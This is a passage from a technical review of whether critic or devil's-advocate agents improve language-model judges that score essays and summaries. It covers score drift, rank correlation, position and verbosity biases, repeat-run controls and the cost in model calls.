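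Giving the two roles to different models did not remove the problem either, and the error depended considerably on which model was strict. RMSE on the essays was 1.143 with Qwen3.5-9B as the strict judge and Gemma3-27B as the lenient one, and 0.746 with the roles reversed. Gemma3-27B scoring alone had an RMSE of 0.528, lower than any of the mixed pairs, so in the worst pairing four rounds of discussion moved it away from its more accurate scores.

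The results from the two neutral judges only partly support the main conclusion that the damage comes chiefly from the opposing roles and not from the discussion. The conclusion is right for the level of the scores, where the neutral pair stayed fairly close to the single assessor, but it is less convincing for the order of the essays. Rho for the essays fell by 0.080 under the strict and lenient roles and by 0.053 with the neutral pair, so the roles explain only a third of the loss. On the summaries, rho fell by 0.049 under the opposing roles and by 0.011 with the neutral pair, so the roles do seem to account for most of the loss there.

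### What remains of the disagreement

Much of the apparent conflict with DEBATE arises because the two systems are strict about different things. DEBATE's critic challenges the score, and a harsher version argues harder for changing it, up or down. In the football example, its objections raised the score from 1 to 5. Song and colleagues' strict judge is hard on the text, so it always pushes scores down. The large rise in RMSE in their experiment is therefore compatible with the higher correlation in DEBATE's. Correlations could not have revealed a downward shift in DEBATE's scores, but its final averages were close enough to the human ones to suggest that no large shift occurred.

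The ranking results are harder to reconcile. On SummEval with GPT-4, replacing the neutral agent with a devil's advocate raised rho by 0.090, but on the same benchmark, replacing two neutral judges with a strict and a lenient one lowered it by 0.038. Several differences between the experiments might explain the opposite results.

One difference is that the strict judge's score enters the final average, while DEBATE's critic gives no score. Averaging explains why the scores were low, but it does not explain well why the ranking got worse. The strict and lenient judges each ranked the essays better alone (0.499 and 0.478) than together (0.424), and averaging two moderately good rankings does not normally produce a worse one, so the harm must have come mostly from the revisions.

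The models are a more promising explanation. Nearly all of the loss in rank correlation came from GPT-4o-mini and the two smaller Gemma models.

| Model | Essays: ρ alone | Essays: ρ after discussion | Summaries: ρ alone | Summaries: ρ after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.516 | 0.315 | 0.481 | 0.296 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.554 | 0.444 | 0.415 | 0.294 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.273 | 0.266 |
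| Gemma3-27B | 0.532 | 0.492 | 0.540 | 0.529 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.477 | 0.473 | 0.449 | 0.460 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.534 | 0.527 | 0.590 | 0.612 |

For the last three models, rho fell by an average of 0.017 on the essays and rose by 0.007 on the summaries. This is no evidence that opposing roles help, and hardly any that they ruin a ranking. Small models may be too easily persuaded for opposing roles to help. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, three copies of Qwen3-4B debated whether answers were correct. Where the copies disagreed at the start, bad arguments from the others swayed the correct one in 35–40% of cases. Kim and colleagues themselves warned that DEBATE might not suit small models. But model weakness cannot fully explain the results, because DEBATE's gain on SummEval was larger with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4.

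The stopping rules also differ. DEBATE's critic can end the discussion by declaring itself satisfied, while the strict and lenient judges always went through four rounds of revision. Their RMSE on the essays generally kept rising after the first exchange. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) likewise found that the accuracy of debating groups often declines from round to round. Finally, DEBATE's main baseline, G-Eval, gave only a number, whereas Song and colleagues' single assessor also had to explain each score, which is known to improve agreement with human raters. A better baseline leaves less room for improvement, but this difference can't explain why the two experiments disagree about opposing and neutral discussion, because the neutral agents gave reasons in both.

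A real disagreement about ranking remains. Settling it would take an experiment that runs DEBATE's critic and a strict judge on the same models and texts, with the same neutral control, and reports both RMSE and rho.

### Told to find faults, or free to agree

How strongly a critic objects depends partly on whether it is allowed to agree at all. The argument for forbidding agreement is that language models are too agreeable. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, wrote eight prompts ranging from a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", which seeks harmony even at the cost of accuracy. Pairs of models with these roles then debated multiple-choice questions. Two copies of Qwen3-32B answered between 81.98% and 83.87% of common-sense questions correctly, depending on their roles, and did worst when both were peacemakers.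 When Qwen debated a Llama model, accuracy ranged from 78.95% to 82.06%, and two troublemakers did best. In most other settings, the best pair combined a troublemaker with a peacemaker.

Too much agreeableness clearly lowered scores, but correcting it helped only a little. The two Qwens scored 83.62% with no assigned roles, and the best of the 45 combinations raised that by a quarter of a point. A single Qwen scored higher, at 85.50%, without any debate.

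Pecher's master's thesis, *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), makes the strongest case for critics that only find fault. Four models of very different sizes each answered questions about common misconceptions, then criticized the others' answers. The prompt told the critics to point out errors and never asked whether they agreed, on the theory that models, like people, reason best when they scrutinize someone else's argument. The group's accuracy rose over four rounds. There was no such gain when the criticism was irrelevant or when the models were identical. The second result is a concern for systems like DEBATE, which run every agent on the same model.

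Pecher also read the exchanges on ten of the questions and judged that about 43% of the critiques did not support the right answer. According to the published proportions, answers were right roughly 90% of the time after a critique that supported the right answer and 53% of the time after one that did not. Some of that difference must come from the questions, since easy questions get both good critiques and good answers. The critics, which had to find something wrong, still made many bad objections, but the experiment did not compare them with critics that were free to agree.

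In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic chose to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge gave better verdicts with the critic than when it heard only the solver defending its own work. The share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that it rejected stayed roughly the same. A critic that objected to everything would struggle to keep that second share from rising. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarize.

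*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) comes closest to testing forced opposition directly. Pairs of recent models, drawn from GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues. In 300 cases, Qian privately instructed one model to oppose the message it was answering, and compared what followed with the same discussion without the instruction. All the instructed replies disagreed, whereas 52.3% of the corresponding replies in the uninstructed discussions strongly agreed. The other model argued back, and the share of its replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%. But it changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the forced opposition.

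These opinion questions have no right answers, so the result doesn't measure accuracy. It suggests that recent models give way to manufactured objections less readily than DEBATE's assessor did in the football example. That protects a good score from a bad critic, but it also means that telling the critic to object more strongly may produce longer arguments and the same scores. Models in Qian's study that changed their answers mostly did so after conceding a point. In one case, the other model had explained how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first had not considered. Qian recommends giving the participants different information instead of making them disagree, though this too is untested.

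Research on code review shows that asking for faults can mislead a model that works alone. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models rejected many correct programs when the prompt asked them to judge the code, explain the verdict and propose a fix. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) describes the same bias and attributes it to the request for a fix, which leads the model to assume that something is broken. Its remedy was to drop that request and have the model list what the code should do before checking each item. A critic of scores could likewise list what the scoring guide requires for a 4 and then check the text against that list.

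### Harsh content and harsh tone

Prompts for language models tend not to separate a critic's objections from its emotional tone, but experiments with people do. *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) compared an objective devil's advocate with a "carping" one, whose criticism was emotional. Participants received the criticism in a written consulting report and worked alone, in face-to-face groups, or in groups that communicated by computer. Those who read the objective criticism made better decisions. The carping version did the most harm in face-to-face groups, which considered the fewest alternatives and produced the worst solutions, yet needed the fewest rounds of voting to agree.

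The experiment varied the manner of the criticism, so it does not support the idea that a critic should object less. A critic can attack every weak point calmly. A language model also may not react to bad temper as a committee does. Still, Song and colleagues' results show similarly quick agreement. The two Qwen3.5-9B judges began a full point apart on the essays, were within a tenth of a point after one exchange, and settled on scores far below the human ones.

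People also respond differently to dissent when the dissenter means it. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey measured how much 201 employees and managers, working in groups of three, sought out information that favored their preferred option. Groups whose members really disagreed did this less than groups that used a devil's advocate. By analogy, a language model critic that objects only when it finds a fault might be more useful than one that always objects, but this is a hypothesis.

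### What to try first

Before adding a critic, a builder should run the assessor alone on texts that people have already scored and compare the two averages. The right severity depends on the gap. Song and colleagues' models already scored texts lower than the human raters did, so a strict role widened the gap. The lenient judge had the smallest RMSE in the experiment, although it ranked texts slightly worse than the single assessor. By contrast, in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of merchant risk assessments, five models scored on average 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 payment-industry experts, so a stricter critic might well have helped. GPT-5.1's scores for its own work were within 0.01 points of the experts' scores, though they looked harsh because they were 0.33 points below the other models' scores.

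*Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) applies this to models that rate search results. Changing the prompt's tone shifts the model's average score. The paper predicts that agreement with human raters on the actual scores will improve if the shift is towards the human average and fall if the shift is away from it. The same reasoning applies to a critic.

The evidence favors starting with a fairly restrained critic. It should check whether the score is too high or too low, and any score it gives should not count toward the result. It should be free to agree, and when it objects it should point to a passage in the text and to the part of the scoring guide that the passage violates or satisfies. One round is enough to begin with, since Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The obvious next thing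 to try is DEBATE's instruction to criticize as much as possible, which did best in the one direct comparison of milder and harsher critics of scores. It is worth keeping if it beats a neutral second agent on the builder's own texts.

The symptom to watch for is an average score that drops further below the human average while the rank correlation barely changes. On the essays, the average score from Qwen3.5-27B's strict and lenient judges fell from 2.76 to 2.32 over four rounds, against a human average of 3.49. Its rank correlation was 0.527, compared with 0.534 for the same model alone, so tracking only correlations would have missed the drop. A builder can detect it by saving the assessor's first score as well as its last.

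How much a critic's excess severity matters depends on what the critic is used for. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that mark essays, found that severity mattered where people used the scores as grades, but could not show that correcting for it changed which models ranked as the best judges. If only the average score has shifted, softening the prompt or adding a constant to the scores will correct most of the problem. The constant needs recalculating whenever the prompt changes, because in the same audit, rewording the scoring guide for English essays changed which models were harsh.

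A fall in rank correlation is worse than a uniform drop in scores, because adding a constant can't correct it. GPT-4o-mini's drop from 0.516 to 0.315 on the essays means the discussion was lowering the wrong scores. An easy way to catch this early is to run the critic on texts that human raters gave full marks and read the objections that lower the score.

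## Checking whether the critic reduces bias

An assessor's scores can agree well with human ratings overall and still be biased, for example toward whichever answer comes first or is longer. Rank correlation and RMSE don't identify these biases, because they measure only how far the scores depart from human ratings. Kim and colleagues presented DEBATE as a way to reduce bias, but they inferred the reduction from correlations and sample dialogues without measuring any specific bias.

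Researchers usually measure a bias by changing the input in a way that might trigger it and calculating the consistency rate, which is how often the verdict stays the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described biases towards an answer's position, towards longer answers and towards the judge's own writing. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to twelve biases, five of which matter most for critics.

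| Bias | What the assessor does | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Favors an answer because of its place in the prompt | Swap the two answers |
| Verbosity | Favors a longer answer that is no better | Pad one answer without adding content |
| Bandwagon | Sides with the supposed majority | Add a sentence saying that most people prefer one answer |
| Chain-of-thought | Changes its verdict when it reasons first | Ask it to solve the problem before comparing the answers |
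| Self-preference | Favors text that it wrote itself | Compare its scores for its own text with other models' scores |

Chain-of-thought bias may not belong on this list. Ye and colleagues found that reasoning before giving a verdict made all six of their models more accurate, by 1% to 7%. A changed verdict may therefore be a corrected mistake, and a test that counts every change as bias would count these corrections as bias too.

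### What a critic can and cannot see

The argument for using a critic is that a biased verdict usually lacks good reasons. An assessor that chose an answer for its length has to justify the choice in some other way, and a critic can show that the justification is weak. A critic running on the same model probably shares the assessor's preferences and would often agree with the verdict if allowed to, so requiring it to object makes it argue for the other answer anyway.

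A critic should work better against some biases than others. Padding is visible in the text, and so is a bandwagon claim that most people prefer the second answer. When Ye and colleagues asked models to look for bias in the material given to an assessor, GPT-4-Turbo recognized the bandwagon claim every time and padding 90% of the time. Claude 3.5 recognized the bandwagon claim 92% of the time and padding every time.

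Position bias doesn't show in a single verdict. An assessor that prefers the first answer will still justify its choice by that answer's content, and only a second run in the opposite order shows that it would have preferred the other answer if that one had come first. The critic normally reads the answers in the same order as the assessor, so it can't make this comparison and may have the same bias. Self-preference is similarly hard to spot from a single verdict, especially when nobody has told the critic which model wrote which answer.

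### A critic told to disagree

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, ran the most direct test of whether a critic reduces these biases. (This is a different group from the Ma and colleagues behind the news-sorting experiment.) Their assessor reads a question and two answers, then scores each answer from 1 to 10 and gives reasons. The higher-scoring answer wins, and equal scores are a tie. The critic then makes at least two critical points about the assessor's judgment and gives its own scores. The researchers encouraged it to reach a different verdict. The assessor can keep or revise its scores, and after three rounds its latest scores decide the result.

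The test used 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 439 from CALM-Alignment, where people had preferred one answer in each pair. Four models (R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3) took part in nine pairings. Ma and colleagues compared the verdicts on the original prompts with those on altered prompts, which provoked every bias in the table except self-preference. Both agents saw the altered version.

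The next table shows the consistency rates on MT-Bench with R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B as both assessor and critic. Round 0 is the assessor alone.

| Round | Position | Verbosity | Bandwagon | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.772 | 0.736 | 0.728 | 0.795 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 0.654 | 0.687 | 0.723 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.652 | 0.681 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.702 | 0.658 | 0.685 | 0.729 |

Consistency fell after one round and then hardly changed. In all 72 combinations of nine pairings, four biases and two benchmarks, the rate after the first round was lower than the assessor's rate alone. The average fall was about 8 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 10). Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias and that further rounds don't reverse this.

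Harsh scoring is unlikely to be the reason. In one published exchange, the assessor gave two Python programs 8 and 4. The critic criticized the assessment and proposed 7 and 3, which the assessor adopted. Lowering both scores by a point leaves the winner unchanged, so the downward drift that distorts single scores mostly cancels out when two scores are compared. But the experiment had no neutral second agent, so it can't show whether the opposing role was to blame.

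The choice of critic made a large difference. This table shows position consistency with R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B as the assessor throughout.

| Critic | Critic's own rate as sole assessor, MT-Bench | MT-Bench, round 1 | MT-Bench, round 3 | CALM-Alignment, round 1 | CALM-Alignment, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.814 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.697 | 0.692 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.677 |
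| GPT-4o-mini | 0.793 | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.821 | 0.594 | 0.617 | 0.581 | 0.588 |

Working alone, DeepSeek-V3 was the most consistent of the four models on MT-Bench, but it did the most damage as a critic. Llama-3.3-70B was almost as consistent alone and did the least damage. A model's reliability as an assessor is therefore a poor predictor of its performance as a critic. DeepSeek-V3 may have argued more persuasively for the opposite verdict, but the published rates don't show how often each critic disagreed or won.

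### Meta-judges and a critic that ignores order

Ma and colleagues also tested meta-judges. Two to four models judge the same pair of answers independently, with no opponent, and another model, the meta-judge, reads their judgments and either selects the best one or writes its own. The researchers shuffled the judgments so that the same model's would not always come first.

Meta-judges were much more stable than debates. Their consistency was on average 1.4 points below that of a single assessor, and their position consistency was about the same. In one of the best cases, GPT-4o-mini's position consistency on CALM-Alignment rose from 0.793 to 0.854 when it wrote its own verdict after reading four judgments. Pools of four judgments raised position consistency significantly when the meta-judge wrote its own verdict (p = 0.046), but this was the only significant improvement in 24 similar tests,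 and chance alone would produce about one. Selecting a judgment and writing a new one worked about equally well.

The researchers then built a critic that should be free of position bias. They took an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, and applied PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its input so that answer order no longer affects it. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's position consistency on MT-Bench rose from 0.793 alone to 0.817 after one round and 0.831 after three. On CALM-Alignment it dipped from 0.793 to 0.786 and then rose to 0.815. Llama-3.3-70B rose only from 0.814 alone to 0.821 on MT-Bench, and on CALM-Alignment it finished at 0.788, well below its 0.823 without a critic.

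These results are better than those with the ordinary critics, but there are two reasons for caution. The researchers did not test the same older model without PINE, so the benefit may come partly from having a weaker critic that the assessor could ignore. A critic unaffected by answer order also tends to favor the same answer in both runs, which makes the assessor's verdicts more consistent even if that answer is wrong. Adding PINE to a meta-judge's pool instead made little difference, and the meta-judge selected PINE's judgments less often than chance.

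### Does inconsistency mean bias?

The fall in consistency is real, but it need not be a rise in bias. Suppose an assessor has no position bias and simply gives its usual verdict on a pair of answers with probability *r*. In a choice between two answers, two independent verdicts agree with probability

agreement = r² + (1 − r)².

The verdicts agree about 77% of the time if *r* is 0.87 and about 69% if *r* is 0.81. An unbiased assessor whose unusual verdicts rose from 13% to 19% would therefore show almost the same fall as R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B did on MT-Bench, from 0.772 to 0.696.

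A critic could easily add this much randomness. Suppose it always argues for the other answer, and the assessor gives way in a fraction *c* of cases, regardless of merit or order. If *A* is the assessor's consistency alone, its consistency after the debate is

A × (c² + (1 − c)²) + (1 − A) × 2c(1 − c).

Giving way to one baseless objection in 13 (a *c* of 7.6%) is enough to lower the rate from 0.772 to 0.696. DeepSeek-V3's result of 0.594 would require a *c* of about 21%. The 7.6% figure is plausible because models in Qian's experiment changed their answers about that often after forced opposition, though some would have done so anyway.

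The results also fit this explanation. Swapping answers, padding one, citing a majority and asking for reasoning have little in common, yet consistency fell under all four. General instability would produce this pattern, whereas it would be a coincidence if the debate had strengthened four separate biases. Ties add to the instability, because changing one score by one point can turn a tie into a win.

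Ma and colleagues limited randomness by fixing the random seeds and setting the models' temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to 0.01. But their tables don't include the obvious check of running the same debate again with nothing changed. Their procedure comes from Ye and colleagues, who did perform this check for single assessors. The two papers use the term "consistency rate" for different measures. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, it means the agreement between two identical runs, and the agreement before and after a change is the "robustness rate". *Judging with Many Minds* calls the second measure the consistency rate and has no equivalent of the first.

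The identical runs can considerably change how much position bias a judge appears to have. On the CALM-Alignment pairs, Ye and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict 81.8% of the time when they swapped the answers and 85.6% of the time when they changed nothing, so most of what looked like position bias was ordinary variation. For GPT-4o the figures were 77.6% and 92.5%, so the order of the answers had a sizable effect. These runs used a temperature of 0.7, which made them more random than the debates.

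Lowering the temperature reduces variation in a model's verdicts but doesn't always remove it. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two models to compare the same 29 pairs of answers repeatedly. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini departed from its most common verdict 13.3% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 13.9%. At a temperature of 0, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9%. The trials also varied the order of the answers, which may explain some of these changes.

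A departure rate of 2.8% implies agreement of about 95% under the simple formula, far above the 0.793 that GPT-4o-mini scored in the position test alone. Random variation therefore probably doesn't explain most of a single assessor's inconsistency at low temperature. It may explain more of a debate's inconsistency, because a small difference in the first message can change every later message. Measuring how much it explains would require rerunning whole debates.

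### The repeat-run control and a measure of direction

Four sets of runs are enough to separate an effect of order from instability:

1. Run the assessor alone twice in each order, changing nothing between the two runs, and record how often the verdicts agree.
2. Compare its verdicts across the two orders.
3. Run the complete debate, including the critic, twice in each order and record the agreement again.
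4. Compare the debate's verdicts across the two orders.

For the assessor alone and then for the debate, subtract the agreement between swapped runs from the agreement between identical runs. In a choice between two answers, this difference has an exact meaning. If *p₁* is the probability that the system chooses a given answer in one order and *p₂* is the probability in the other order, then

agreement in identical runs − agreement in swapped runs = average of (p₁ − p₂)².

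The difference is zero only if order has no effect on the probabilities. The critic has increased the effect of order if the difference is larger for the debate than for the assessor alone.

The invented figures below show why the control matters.

| System | Identical runs | Swapped runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor alone | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Assessor and critic | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

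With the critic, order affects the verdicts less than before, but the verdicts vary more at random, so consistency falls from 0.77 to 0.70. Under the usual test, this drop would look like worse position bias. The two problems need different remedies, because repeating the debate in the same order and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation but doesn't remove a preference for the first answer.

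This control is weak at very low temperatures, where identical runs may match almost perfectly even though any trivial change would alter the debate's verdict. A second control can address this by making a change that has no plausible link to bias, such as rewording the instructions. Yagubyan found that an equivalent prompt changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases, so such a change can have a large effect. If swapping the answers changes the verdict no more often than rewording the instructions does, there is little reason to attribute the changes to position bias.

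The direction of the changes provides a separate check. When a verdict depends on order, the assessor has chosen either the first answer both times or the second answer both times. Random variation produces equal numbers of each on average. A simple measure is therefore

net position bias = (pairs where the first answer won both times − pairs where the second won both times) / all pairs.

A value near zero means no overall preference for either position. For verbosity and bandwagon bias, the equivalent measure is the number of verdicts that move towards the padded or supposedly popular answer minus the number that move away from it. Even padding can count against an answer, since Ye and colleagues found that some models were biased against very long answers. For chain-of-thought bias, it is more useful to check whether the verdicts moved towards the human labels.

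Lin Shi and Chiyu Ma, who also worked on *Judging with Many Minds*, had already applied both checks to 15 single assessors with colleagues in *Judging the Judges* (2024). They asked each model the same question three times and recorded the share of its most common answer. For Llama-3.3-70B on MT-Bench, the share was 0.96, which means that two runs agree about 92% of the time when there are two choices. Its position consistency was lower, at 0.80. This difference supports their conclusion that position bias in capable models is more than random variation.

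The study scored the direction of position bias from −1, for an assessor that always chooses the first answer, to 1, for one that always chooses the second. GPT-4 scored 0.02 on MT-Bench, even though swapping the answers changed 18% of its verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench but 0.22 on DevBench, a set of software tasks, where it leaned towards the second answer. A score near zero can also result from preferring the first answer on some tasks and the second on others, so the score is worth calculating separately for each kind of task.

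Newer models still need these checks. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave conflicting verdicts in 25.3% of cases when the order of the answers was swapped, and Qwen3-4B did so in 44.4%. It recommends judging every pair in both orders, which exposes these conflicts without a critic.

Unstable verdicts are also useful, because they are more likely to be wrong. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, had small reasoning models choose between proposed answers to mathematics problems, then tested each choice in one of three ways. Asking again changed wrong choices more often than right ones, by 32.5 percentage points. Reversing the order of the answers gave a difference of 34.3 points, barely more than repeating the question. Showing the chosen answer once and its strongest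 rival twice gave the largest difference, 40.7 points, changing 59.8% of wrong choices and 19.1% of right ones. A critic might be used as a similar test, with a person reviewing the verdicts it overturns, but nobody appears to have tried this on text scoring.

### When agents give way to each other

The calculation with *c* assumes that assessors sometimes accept objections for bad reasons, and research on sycophancy between agents gives reason to think they do. Yao and colleagues describe how a debater may abandon a correct answer to agree with the others, and how a model judging the debate may repeat a polished or confident argument despite its errors. DEBATE's assessor is vulnerable to both kinds of sycophancy because it defends a score and also decides whether an objection is sound.

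Telling an assessor to value accuracy may not stop a bad critic from persuading it to abandon a right answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested a prompt that offered agents a reward for being correct, to discourage them from agreeing for its own sake. The agents still changed from right answers to wrong ones about as often as they did without the prompt. This is discouraging because the assessor's prompt is the obvious place to guard against a bad critic, although the experiment did not include an assigned devil's advocate.

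*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) notes that earlier work on agents giving way to one another did not separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of the prompt's arrangement. Studies of critics have the same gap. An assessor may revise its verdict because an objection is persuasive, or because the prompt now contains someone else's review and asks for a new answer. Replacing the critic's message with irrelevant text of the same length would help distinguish the two. If the irrelevant text changes nearly as many verdicts, the critic's arguments have little effect.

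### Correcting diagnoses already known to be wrong

Group discussion did much better in a medical simulation. Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, collected 16 cases in which doctors had made a wrong diagnosis because of a cognitive bias. Fifteen came from published reports. Because GPT-4 Turbo might have seen those in training, they also included one from a doctor's own experience. The model received only the information available before the original diagnosis.

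One agent, playing a junior doctor who jumps to conclusions but welcomes feedback, gave a first diagnosis. A second junior doctor acted as devil's advocate, looking for inconsistencies and proposing alternatives. A recorder summarized the discussion. Two larger versions each added a fourth agent, either a specialist or a senior doctor told to point out cognitive biases. After the discussion, the first doctor gave its two most likely diagnoses, and Ke and colleagues counted the case as correct if either was right. They ran each version five times on every case.

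| Diagnosis by | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 0 of 80 | 51 of 80 (64%) |
| Four agents, with specialist | 0 of 80 | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Four agents, with senior doctor | 0 of 80 | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Three human doctors | 13 of 48 (27%) | 23 of 48 (48%) |

In one case, a young woman had sudden chest pain, and the report on her X-ray wrongly said it showed nothing acute. The first agent diagnosed a blood clot in the lung. After the discussion, the version with the senior doctor reached the correct diagnosis, a collapsed lung, in all five runs. An objection helps in a case like this because it makes the model reconsider misleading evidence.

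The human doctors each worked alone and named three possible diagnoses, while the agents could name only two, so the number of guesses did not favor the agents in the final comparison. But the improvement from 0% to 76% overstates what the discussion achieved. The first diagnosis was a single guess from an agent told to be hasty, while the final answer allowed two guesses after more thought. The same agent would probably have made some of the gain without any discussion if it had slowed down and listed two possibilities.

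The experiment also can't show what the devil's advocate contributed, because all three versions included one. The version with the senior doctor got ten more answers right than the smallest group, but these were repeated runs on the same 16 cases, so the difference could be chance. Ke and colleagues report that the discussions identified biases such as anchoring and premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis too soon. Identifying a bias doesn't show that it was reduced, and these biases differ from an assessor's preference for long answers or for whichever answer appears first.

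The most serious limitation is the choice of cases. Every first diagnosis was wrong, so changing it could only help or do nothing. In ordinary practice most first diagnoses may be right, and a devil's advocate can talk a doctor out of them. Suppose that 90% are right and the discussion corrects 76% of the others. That adds 7.6 correct diagnoses per 100 patients, but the discussion does net harm if it also overturns more than about 8% of the correct first diagnoses. A useful follow-up would mix misdiagnosed cases with similar ones that doctors got right, and run the same agents with and without the devil's advocate.

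### Self-preference and a statistical correction

None of these experiments measured whether an assigned opponent reduces self-preference, although self-preference is an obvious concern when the assessor and the critic are the same model. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied identical agents discussing a choice without an opponent. Six copies of GPT-3.5 compared answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over seven rounds. At low temperatures, a modest initial preference for GPT-3.5's answers became a strong shared preference within one or two rounds, and agreement with human labels fell. GPT-4 showed a similar trend in favor of its own answers.

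Okawa explains this with a model from physics. In its simplest form, a large group's average leaning *m*, from −1 to 1, changes from one round to the next according to

m(next) = tanh[β(J × m + h)].

Here *h* is the agents' built-in preference, *J* is how strongly they conform, and *β* rises as randomness falls. When *β* × *J* is greater than 1, even a slight preference can carry almost the whole group to one side. The effect is more gradual in smaller groups and weaker when different models are mixed. An opponent should in principle push against the group's leaning, which is a reason to test one here. But the result also makes *Judging with Many Minds* harder to interpret. Its very low temperature reduces random variation, but also makes conforming agents most likely to strengthen a bias they share. Without a measure of direction, its data can't rule out that the debates increased bias as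 well as instability.

Self-preference varies widely between models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models from 2024 and early 2025 judge one another's answers and their own. Self-ratings ranged from 38% below the other models' ratings, for GPT-4o, to 90% above them, for GLM-4-Flash. A critic that always objects when an assessor praises its own work would help correct GLM-4-Flash's overrating but could make GPT-4o's underrating worse.

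Zhang and colleagues correct the ratings statistically instead of arguing with the assessor. They start with Elo ratings, a method from chess that turns many pairwise results into one rating for each competitor. After each comparison,

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is normally a fixed number that sets how far one result moves the rating. UDA uses a small neural network to choose *K* for each comparison and to replace the 1 or 0 with a fraction. The network considers how closely the two answers resemble each other and how closely each resembles the assessor's own answer to the same question. A close resemblance to the assessor's own answer warns of self-preference. Training pulls the assessors' ratings towards their average and needs no human labels.

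On 100 new questions with human ratings, the correction cut the spread between assessors by 63% and raised their average correlation with the human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812, but the plain average of all ten assessors' uncorrected ratings reached 0.89. Anyone who already has ratings from ten models would do better to average them. The correction is more useful for someone who can use only one assessor and has a network trained earlier on several assessors.

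UDA's results also show that agreement between assessors is an unreliable goal. Without information about the assessor's own answer, the network brought the assessors slightly closer together, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, worse than with no correction. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that if most assessors prefer long answers, training them towards their average can reinforce that preference. A critic that checks for padding could at least flag it in a particular answer.

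## Comparing the critic with other designs and with its cost

A critic can improve an assessor's scores and still be a waste of money, because the same budget might buy a larger improvement in a simpler way. In a system like DEBATE, the assessor gives a first score, and each full round then adds one call to the critic and one to the assessor. For *n* full rounds,

model calls per text = 1 + 2n.

DEBATE's results levelled off at four rounds, which take nine calls. Scoring 1,000 texts for one quality therefore takes 1,000 calls with a single assessor and up to 9,000 with a critic. Rating four qualities separately multiplies both figures by four. If the Commander that relays the messages is also a language model, its calls are extra, but ordinary code can do that job.

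Early stopping can save much of this. If the critic accepts the first score, the text takes only two calls, and if it accepts the first revision, the text takes four. Suppose the critic accepts any score it sees with probability *s*. The average is then

calls per text = 1 + (2 − s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s.

The table applies this to 1,000 texts with a limit of four rounds.

| Chance that the critic accepts a score | Calls for 1,000 texts |
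|---|---|
| 0% | 9,000 |
| 25% | 5,785 |
| 50% | 3,813 |
| 75% | 2,660 |
| 100% | 2,000 |

Even a critic that accepts every score doubles the number of calls, and one that must always object uses all nine calls for every text. A harsher critic therefore requires more calls, whether or not it improves accuracy.

The cost grows faster than the number of calls, because each new call rereads the discussion so far. Suppose the instructions, article and summary total 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for), and each message adds 200. A single assessor reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200. Over the nine calls in four full rounds, the assessor and critic together read 16,200 tokens and write 1,800. At the GPT-4o prices that Kumar and colleagues quote, $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, assessing 1,000 texts costs $4.50 with a single assessor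 and $58.50 with four full rounds, or 13 times as much. A discount for repeated input would narrow the gap.

### Who attacks, who defends and who decides

DEBATE's assessor both defends its score and rules on the critic's objections, whereas other designs divide these jobs among more agents.

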